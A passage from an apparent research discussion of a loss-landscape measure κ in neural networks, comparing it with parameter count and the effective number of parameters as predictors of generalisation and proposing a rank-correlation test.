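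Comparing κ across architectures requires caution. In the same study, wider networks ended with a proportionally higher κ, although networks of every width generalised. For the network above, Cullen and colleagues' formula gives a κ of 80,896, close to 81,408, which is half the network's number of weights, so κ at such a solution mostly reflects the number of parameters.

None of these studies ranks a varied collection of finished networks by κ or basin volume and by a summary of the spectrum, then compares both rankings with test error, and no other published study seems to have done so. The most useful baseline for κ would be the effective number of parameters with α set to b log m, because the two agree up to a factor of 2 in a quadratic valley. That number already did well in Shoham and colleagues' tests, so an estimate of κ could do well even if degeneracy contributed nothing. Only a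 higher τ for κ than for the effective number on the same networks would be evidence that the shape of the loss beyond the quadratic approximation helps predict generalisation.
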